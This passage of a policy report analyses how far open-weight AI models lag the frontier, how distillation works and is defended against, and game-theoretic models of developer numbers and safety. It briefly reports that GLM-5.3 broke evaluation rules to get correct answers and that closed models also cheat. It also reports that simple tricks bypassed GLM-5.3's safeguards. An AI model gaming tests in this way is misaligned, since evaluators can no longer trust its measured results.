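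| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | almost 7 | AISI |

The choice of test therefore matters more than the choice of model, and a lag quoted without its test means little.

### The trend since 2024

According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, the first open model to approach the frontier was Meta's Llama 2, in mid-2023. Since 2024 the lag has gone up and down without a clear trend. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Llama 3.1, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. On cybersecurity, however, AISI found that the lag narrowed from 6 to 10 months for models from early and mid-2025 to between 4 and 7 months in 2026. Barry's later estimate doesn't continue that trend, but it uses different tests.

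A single release can change the lag substantially. DeepSeek's V3 was almost ten months behind in December 2024, the widest gap that *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 a few weeks later.

Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop, in which better internal models speed up the leader's research, would have widened the gap. The gap between public models has hardly grown in more than two years, which is good evidence that trailing developers have been able to follow the leaders so far. It is weaker evidence about whether the loop exists, because the leaders' best models may not be public.

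### Sources of error

A small difference in score can change a model's measured lag by months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, a little under six months after GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so if Kimi K2.5 had scored one point lower, its lag would have been more than nine months. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.5 runs from about 145 to 155, so averages over many models are more reliable than any single model's lag.

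Developers can also train their models for the tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. We would expect this difference if open models' developers trained more heavily for public tests, though private tests may also cover harder or less common tasks.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are mixed on this point. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Scores bunch together near the top of an easy test, so comparing odds (the share passed divided by the share failed) is fairer. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one. But the odds of Anthropic's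 Claude Opus 4.8 were 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so GPT-5.5 may just be unusually good at rewriting programs.

A model can also get correct answers by breaking a test's rules. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an evaluation by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 violated its instructions. An evaluator who checks only the answers would give full marks for this. Closed models cheat too, so it isn't clear how much cheating changes the measured lag.

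Differences between tasks are easier to establish. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general index, but UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much larger gap in hacking. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test, models had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The best models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Outside hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

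Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the measured one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Measuring from the release instead of the announcement shortens the lag of any model that later matched o3 by four months. Outsiders can't measure this delay when a company doesn't announce a model before releasing it.

Safety delays by the leading developers also make followers look faster than they are. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, explain that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted cyber defenders because it could build sophisticated attacks by itself. Raschka counts only publicly available models, so he doesn't measure the lag from a restricted model like this one. Open developers sometimes wait too, but not for long. Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's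 weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that models with capabilities like Mythos Preview's had arrived five months after its announcement. That is shorter than the lag Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May, when he said China was six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities, as quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

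AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them, which would make the measured lag too long. But the other errors mostly make open models look closer than they are, so the true lag is probably longer than three months. For difficult tasks that developers have not specifically trained for, 6 to 10 months seems a better guess.

### Comparing the lag with falling costs

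The cost-based lag formula, t = ln(1/b) / ln(g), can also be solved for g, the factor by which the cost of a given capability falls each year. The inputs are then the measured lag t, in years, and the follower's budget as a fraction b of the leader's. For a three-month lag at a tenth of the budget, ln(g) = ln(10)/0.25, so costs would have to fall 10,000-fold a year. If both companies' budgets also grow 3.5-fold a year, the necessary fall is smaller by that factor.

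| Measured lag | Yearly fall needed, constant budgets | Yearly fall needed, growing budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10,000-fold | 2,900-fold |
| 4 months | 1,000-fold | 290-fold |
| 6 months | 100-fold | 29-fold |
| 8 months | 32-fold | 9-fold |
| 10 months | 16-fold | 4.5-fold |

The estimates of training costs suggest a three- to fourfold fall, which is close only to the last row, and only if budgets grow. Falling costs therefore explain most of the lag if it is 8 to 10 months, as the private benchmarks indicate, but something else must be helping the followers a great deal if the public benchmarks are right.

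Larger budgets are one possibility. With g at 4 and growing budgets, a six-month lag would require about a quarter of the leader's budget instead of a tenth. Epoch AI's compute estimates don't support this, at least for Kimi K2.5. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, 11 times as much, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative.

Another explanation is that some leaders use compute inefficiently. If Epoch AI's equally speculative figure for Grok 4 is right, GPT-5 outperformed Grok 4 a month later with about an eighth of the compute, and Kimi K2.5 did so the following January with about a ninetieth. The largest training run is therefore a poor measure of how much compute a capability requires, and a follower that copies the most efficient leader has a smaller gap to close than the formula assumes.

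Followers can also improve a model without paying for a new pretraining run. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, and eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that, according to the company, both use the same 700-billion-parameter base model. All the gains came from more reinforcement learning and new training environments. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai also describe much of their work openly, so each can use what the others find.

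The Decoder points out that Kimi K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation that Moonshot trained it on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. A model trained this way might do well on the kinds of task those outputs covered and badly on others. But training for benchmarks would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from uneven scores which of the two happened.

### Developing a capability and downloading one

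A company that wants a capability but not to develop the next one can download an open model. It then trails the frontier by as much as the best open model does, however small its budget.

Open-weight models can be cheap to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack, using up to 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

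For an attacker, an open model may even be the best one available. CAISI measured what the leading closed models could do with their outer safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers cannot switch them off. In Anthropic's tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against the safeguarded Claude models. The gap in what a criminal can actually use is therefore smaller than the six or seven months Barry estimates for the gap in ability.

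Some companies train open models further. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained its own coding model on top of an open model from Moonshot. Cognition now controls a strong coding model and can improve it further, but this doesn't show that it could build one from the beginning, because Moonshot had done the pretraining. Such companies might get as far as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, since Z.ai built it on the public GLM-5.2 weights, and anyone with the right staff and enough chips could have started from the same weights.

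The number of companies like Cognition could therefore rise while the number of original developers stays the same or falls. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and the others stopped publishing weights, or if the US chip rule of November 2026 slowed them down, Cognition would keep its model but have no better base for the next one. Its lag would then grow by one day each day unless it paid for its own pretraining. Weights that have already been downloaded would keep working, because nobody can recall them.

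## Experiments and incidents on distillation

On public benchmarks, the best open models are only three or four months behind the leaders. Falling costs can't explain why the gap is so small, but distillation might, because a follower that trains on a leader's outputs gets some of the leader's ability without repeating its experiments. American laboratories have accused several Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. If distillation works as well as those laboratories say, many more companies could get close to the frontier.

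### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, showed how to pass the ability of a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student". Take a model that labels pictures. An ordinary training example contains only the right label, such as "dog". A trained teacher gives every possible label a score, z, and the scores contain more information, for example that this dog looks much more like a wolf than like a car. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

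p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is the "temperature". Suppose the teacher scores dog 6, wolf 3 and car −1. At T = 1 the probabilities are 95%, 5% and 0.1%, so the student would learn little beyond the right label. At T = 3 they are 68%, 25% and 7%, and the student can learn the resemblance to a wolf much more easily.

The student then adjusts its own probabilities to minimise a loss with two parts. In the notation of *In Teacher We Trust* (2016), with Hinton and colleagues' T² correction added, it is

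L = T² × H(teacher, student) + λ × H(right answer, student)

H is the cross-entropy, −Σ p_i log q_i, which is smallest when the student's probabilities q match the target p. The first term uses the high temperature for both models, and the second uses T = 1. A higher temperature weakens the first term's effect on training by a factor of T², so multiplying that term by T² cancels this. The number λ sets how much the right answers count.

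A language model predicts the next token in the same way, by giving a probability to every token in its vocabulary. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that companies selling access to a model generally don't reveal these probabilities, so a rival can't use this loss. The rival instead collects the teacher's written answers and trains its own model to predict them token by token. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns the intermediate steps too. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

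A newer method, on-policy distillation, combines the two. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token. This again requires access to the teacher's probabilities, so it suits a developer that owns the teacher or has downloaded an open one.

### What students learn in experiments

The early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed hardly any improvement over the base models, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The models reproduced ChatGPT's style but not its factual accuracy. More imitation data helped little, while a better base model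 helped a lot.

By 2025, developers could distill into better base models and train them on reasoning. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller open models, including four based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this training takes about 4 billion tokens and reports the models' results on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader mathematics test (MATH) and PhD-level science (GPQA).

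| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scores well on MATH and poorly on everything else. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. The largest student kept 80% of R1's advantage over guessing, and the smallest kept 19%. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning alone on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reached only 47% on AIME. Distillation worked much better for a model of that size.

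Distillation can work with very little data. In a 2025 project called s1, researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems, with reasoning that came from Google's Gemini. Its score on the AIME math exam rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. These scores are rough because AIME has only 30 questions. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the model had probably learned most of it in pretraining, and the examples taught it to work through a problem step by step. A weak base model would have had much less knowledge to use.

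*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much it helps to train a model on reasoning as well as answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small Llama model scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone. When the training data included reasoning from Google, Anthropic or OpenAI models, it scored between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH set, it scored 11% after training on answers alone, and reasoning added only one to five points. The starting score below 1% suggests that the model wasn't formatting its answers correctly, so some of the large gain on GSM8K may come from learning the format.

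On-policy distillation transfers procedures more easily than knowledge. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), a student with 4 billion parameters had to recall numbers from tables and combine them step by step. After on-policy training, it followed the steps without error but got most of the numbers wrong, giving 0135 instead of 8135, for instance. Training on the same teacher's written answers corrected the numbers. On-policy training from another teacher taught the student a new skill, working out a branching calculation in the right order. The difference is probably because the teacher grades only what the student writes, and a student that has never seen a number rarely writes it by chance.

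Distillation can also make a student model worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that students improved in most set-ups, but on some tasks at least one student performed worse after distillation than before. Researchers may miss such losses because, according to *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), they usually check only whether the student matches the teacher's main score. Users may miss them too. According to Epoch AI, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

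### The accusations against Chinese developers

After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of using the reasoning of OpenAI's models. In early 2026, OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, Computer Weekly reported. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

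Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It accused three companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and seven in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An exchange is one request to Claude and its response.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
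| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using technical records of the traffic and, in some cases, what other companies had seen. The records matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing matched MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

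The US government has gone further than the laboratories. In April, the White House accused China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, according to CyberScoop, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six companies and called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

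China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published.

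In July the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied on X that Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes the reply and reports that several AI experts saw no evidence for the charge. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, agrees that Fable 5 probably played no part. Most of the Moonshot traffic that Anthropic's September account describes in detail went to the older Opus models, which also fits Xian's point, but his reply doesn't address whether Moonshot trained K3 on Opus.

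OpenAI also accused Moonshot on 30 September but offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

Outsiders can't inspect the traffic records, and the accusers compete with the accused, but outsiders can check whether the alleged scale would matter. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the February figures for Moonshot and MiniMax at a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open American model, used about 20 billion tokens at the same stage of training, so the alleged amount could noticeably improve a model. Interconnects considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek is 80 times larger and covers only two weeks, so if it is right, that judgement no longer holds.

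However, the exchange counts overstate the amount of training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers, but it doesn't claim that they saved every exchange for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected.

Several Chinese models have generated text identifying themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs. Some distillation very likely took place, but a model could learn to produce such text from data that contributed little to its ability.

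### What a follower gains

Distillation data is cheap compared with research compute. At $20 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5, 400 billion tokens would cost $8 million, while MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in about a year. Distillation also lets companies use someone else's chips, which matters to Chinese companies that can afford more chips than they can get.

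Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broad frontier capability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in that case.

Even a several-fold saving would shorten the lag substantially. On the earlier cost estimates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget should be about 10 months behind. If distillation lets it get three times as much from each dollar, the lag falls to between five and six months. With a sixfold gain, it falls to just over two months. Distillation could therefore account for the whole difference between the lag expected from costs and the three or four months seen on public benchmarks. This calculation is generous because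 it applies the saving to the follower's entire budget and none of the leader's, though leaders routinely distil their own large models.

Lambert doubts that the gain is so large now. He argues that a million or so good examples get a model started in a new field, such as research-level physics, but that the developer then has "a ton" of work left to match GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Much of that work is reinforcement learning, where most of the compute goes on generating the student model's own attempts, which another company's model can't generate for it. As reinforcement learning has grown, the share of a model's ability that comes from copied examples has shrunk. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) likewise calls distillation helpful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

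That seems more plausible than the American agencies' view that distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy. Seven companies allegedly had access to Claude's outputs, and their models differ widely in quality, so something besides access must matter. The need for a strong base model is the most important limit on the number of developers. A newcomer has to pretrain one or download one, and if it downloads one, it depends on both the base model's maker and the teacher model's owner.

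### Whether a student can overtake its teacher

Developers usually run the teacher on many tasks, check the results and train the student only on the successes. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) points out that this removes the hardest tasks from the data. On a test of customer-service agents, GPT-4o failed in 473 of 834 attempts, and a student trained only on the successful attempts has no examples of how to get past the steps where GPT-4o went wrong.

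Filtering can still make a student more reliable than its teacher. If the teacher solves a certain kind of problem in four attempts out of ten, the developer can train the student on only those four correct solutions. The student may then succeed eight times out of ten. A student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths. But to solve problems that none of its teachers ever solves, it needs another kind of training, such as its own reinforcement learning.

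Student models have occasionally outperformed their teachers. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was once better than the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it well. In *Rethinking Knowledge Distillation for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a small student predicted text better than its teacher, though a larger student only retained the teacher's accuracy. In both cases the developer had full access to the teacher, which a rival using an API doesn't have.

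A rival also loses time while it trains a new model. Epoch AI assumes this takes about three months, during which the leader advances, and concludes that a follower can pass the frontier only through its own innovations. Distillation may help indirectly, because a company that spends less on catching up has more money for new ideas. So far, no company accused of distillation has taken a clear overall lead.

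### Whether leaders can stop it

The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the general public can't use. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's hacking abilities within months. Anthropic says Z.ai first tried to copy such abilities from Fable, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American laboratory's top model. One leading developer's restrictions therefore do little to stop others from copying such abilities if another sells a model that is nearly as good, and the more leading developers there are, the harder it is to restrict every model that could be distilled.

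Companies can also show only a summary of the model's reasoning, as Anthropic now does. In *The Distillation Game*, student models still learned something useful from summaries, though less than from full reasoning.

Another approach is to make the outputs bad for training while keeping them useful to customers. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), student models got worse when trained on reasoning that the defenders had rewritten, but simply asking the teacher model for unhelpful reasoning left accuracy within 3% of normal. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes how some such students become overconfident and others keep correcting themselves without settling on an answer. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) gets a similar effect by changing the teacher's writing style, though it is much weaker on multiple-choice questions.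 In that paper's test of an older defence, one student still reached 91% by learning from the undamaged early part of each response. All of these experiments used small students and fixed procedures, but a real laboratory would notice that its model was getting worse and throw the data away.

Leading laboratories probably won't stop selling API access, because the business is too important, according to Interconnects. Followers could also turn to open models. Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model itself but used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This was legal, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid rivals to train on their models' outputs. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher anyway, according to Lambert.

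Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that if leaders managed to cut off access, the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have plenty of their own data. Followers could still learn from one another's open models, but those models would contain none of the leaders' discoveries since the cut-off.

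## Formal models of what more developers do to safety

How much the number of developers matters for safety depends on how a governance measure is meant to work. There are five ways a measure can rely on there being few developers.

| The measure works only if | Example | Effect of more developers |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can examine each developer | Testing every powerful model before release | The work grows in proportion |
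| Every developer agrees | A joint pause | One refusal is enough to block it, and a refusal becomes likelier |
| No developer defects | Keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation | There are more chances for one of them to release it |
| All developers buy from a few suppliers | Limits on advanced chips | Small, as long as the suppliers stay few |
| The leader is far enough ahead to spend time on safety | A leader that delays a release to fix its model | Close rivals shorten the lead, but distant ones may not |

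A simple test of any proposal is whether it would work with 5, 20 and 100 developers. Five is close to the number of leading developers today. Twenty is between the 12 developers that had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025 and the 47 that sell language models through the cloud. The number could reach 100 if firms that retrain open models count as developers.

When someone must examine each developer, the work grows in proportion to the number of developers. If a thorough evaluation takes ten specialists three months, and each developer releases two major models a year, evaluating 5 developers takes 25 full-time specialists, 20 developers takes 100, and 100 developers takes 500. The effects of more developers on agreement, defection and the leader's lead are harder to judge, because they depend on how developers respond to one another.

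### How often at least one developer acts

Suppose that several developers each have a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and each must decide whether to publish its weights. All of them want what is best for the world, but they judge the benefits and dangers separately and sometimes get them wrong. If publishing is in fact harmful, it takes only one developer that is too optimistic to cause the harm. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly going ahead, the probability that at least one does is

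P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 2%, that is about 10% for 5 developers, 33% for 20 and 87% for 100.

In the model, each developer's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. A p of 2% means that the action is quite clearly bad, with a true value about two standard deviations of the error below zero. If the true value is only one standard deviation below zero, p is 16%, and with four developers the chance of a mistake is about 50%.

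N is the number of decisions, not the number of developers. Five developers that each face 20 such decisions are as likely to make at least one mistake as 100 developers that face one each, so having few developers gives less protection over a decade than over a single release.

The same formula applies when every developer must agree. If each has a 2% chance of refusing, the chance that all agree is 90% with 5 developers, 67% with 20 and 13% with 100. If each has a 10% chance of refusing, it is 59% with 5, 12% with 20 and almost zero with 100.

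These numbers assume that developers err independently, but they surely don't, since they read the same research and hire one another's staff. Suppose instead that in nine cases out of ten nobody would act, and in the tenth a shared mistake gives each developer a 20% chance of acting. Each developer's average chance of acting is still 2%, but the probability that at least one acts is now 7% for 5 developers and 10% for either 20 or 100, so going from 20 developers to 100 adds almost no risk.

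Differences between developers can instead raise the overall probability. If five careful developers have a p of 1% each and 15 newcomers have 5% each, the overall probability is 56%, against 33% for 20 developers at 2%. Whether newcomers are less careful matters more than their exact number, and we know little about it.

The formula also assumes that any one developer can cause the full harm. This assumption fits the publication of model weights, which nobody can reverse, but fits poorly when the danger falls mainly on the developer itself. *To regulate or not* (2019), for example, models an AI race in which a participant that skips safety steps bears the risk of disaster alone.

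Developers can also correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence when many others could act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the action's true value and the errors in developers' estimates are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A lone developer should act on any positive estimate, one of two only on an estimate above 0.54, and one of four only on an estimate above 1. The same calculation for larger groups gives thresholds of about 1.1 for 5 developers, 1.8 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that people treat the curse as a flaw in any group of agents, when it doesn't apply to agents who reason this way. That is right in theory, but each developer would need to know roughly how many others could act, which gets harder as open models spread. Developers that profit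 from acting also have a reason to set the threshold too low.

A binding majority vote would do much better. At p = 2%, a majority of five developers would wrongly approve the action less than once in 10,000 cases, and larger groups would err even less often if their members' errors were independent. In this model, more developers are dangerous only because each can act without the others' consent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone has often turned out well, as when Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, so a rule that prevented it in every case would also prevent some good outcomes.

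### How patient developers must be to keep an agreement

Companies that agree to slow down face much the same problem as companies that agree to keep prices high. Each is better off if all comply, but each gains if it alone cheats. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first among the factors that affect whether such cooperation lasts.

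The textbook model has N identical firms that share a total profit of Π in each period. A firm that cheats undercuts the others slightly and takes all of Π once. The others respond with a price war, and nobody earns anything afterwards. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning the value today of a dollar in the next period. Complying forever is worth (Π/N)/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth Π. Firms comply if

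(Π/N)/(1 − δ) ≥ Π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

A "period" is the time it takes the others to notice and respond, so the condition also limits how long cheating can go unnoticed. The limits below assume that firms discount the future at 20% a year.

| Firms | Lowest discount factor | Longest time before the others respond |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 15 months |
| 20 | 0.95 | 3 months |
| 100 | 0.99 | 20 days |

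An annual inspection would be enough with five firms, but with 100, someone would have to catch a secret training run within three weeks, which is less time than many large runs take.

A developer that breaks a pause probably can't take the whole market before the others respond. If it can take only a quarter of the market, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 4/N, so 20 developers need a discount factor of just 0.80. But the model assumes that the others can punish the cheater later. If a short lead gives a developer a permanent advantage, the others can't punish it effectively, and even two very patient developers would cheat. Studies of real cartels haven't found a consistent relationship between the number of firms and how often they collude, so the exact thresholds aren't very reliable.

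A price-fixing cartel also lacks the main reason to slow AI down, which is that a disaster would hurt everyone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds this shared risk to a model of two profit-maximising firms. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, and both firms risk losing all future profit whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (no firm gains by changing its own plan). If the risk is moderate, the firms may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. In the model, cooperation therefore needs no outside enforcement if the firms believe the danger is large enough. Because the model has only two firms, it can't show whether 20 would cooperate.

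Fudenberg and Koh also model the case where firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them. The longer the delay before deployment, the larger the lead a cheater can build before its rival notices, and the harder it is to keep both firms from racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models restraint between countries, adds that a country has less time to respond to a secret advance when the rival making it is at the same level. More developers close to the frontier would therefore make hidden progress more dangerous, even if each were no more likely to cheat.

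### When teams trade safety for speed

Competition can also reduce safety when developers have made no agreements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses customers to a less cautious competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of competition as a race among n teams to build the first transformative AI.

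Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is their "enmity". A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

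Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the extra chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n because all teams are equally likely to win. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

s = μ/(en), and a disaster risk of 1 − μ/(en).

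If μ is at least en, teams take full precautions and the risk is zero. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams grows, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two more cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which all capabilities are public. At e = 1 and μ = 4, where the full range of capability is worth four times as much as dropping every precaution, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

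| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 20 | 80% | 81% | 81% |
| 100 | 96% | 96% | 96% |

When capabilities are public, the leading team bases its safety level on its lead over the second team, Δ. It chooses a level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With n teams, the average lead is μ/(n + 1). For μ = 4, that falls from 0.67 with 5 teams to 0.19 with 20 and 0.04 with 100.

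Adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, but with 20 teams it rises to 64%.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, information makes the race more dangerous, whereas Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy does. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and can't respond to each other. A leader that learns only that a rival is close behind will hurry, but if both can also see when the other slows down, they can hold back together. Publishing capabilities without any agreement to slow down could therefore do harm.

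### Whether developers far behind matter

Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range, so each extra team is as likely as any other to take the lead. Most new AI developers have instead joined the second tier. If 15 newcomers are all weaker than the current second team, the gap between first and second doesn't change. In the version of the model where teams know each other's capabilities, the risk doesn't change either. So the number of developers near the top is a better guide to the pressure on the leader than the total number.

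Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, predict that laggards will drop out. Each team in their model has a competition coefficient, a/c − b, where a is its best possible chance of success, c is its cost per unit of research and b measures how hard the problem is for it. If teams maximise their chance of winning, subject to breaking even on average, only the team with the highest coefficient invests. For example, if two teams both have a = 0.5 and b = 1, a team with costs of 0.1 has a coefficient of 4 and invests in 4 units of research, while a rival with costs of 0.125 has a coefficient of 3 and invests nothing.

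The result depends on the stronger team's goal. If that team maximises profit instead, it invests only 0.8 and the weaker team invests 2.2. The basic version also predicts a single competitor unless two are exactly tied, which is wrong for today's industry. One reason is that developers can earn money without winning. Naudé and Dimitri model this as a second prize and find that it increases investment.

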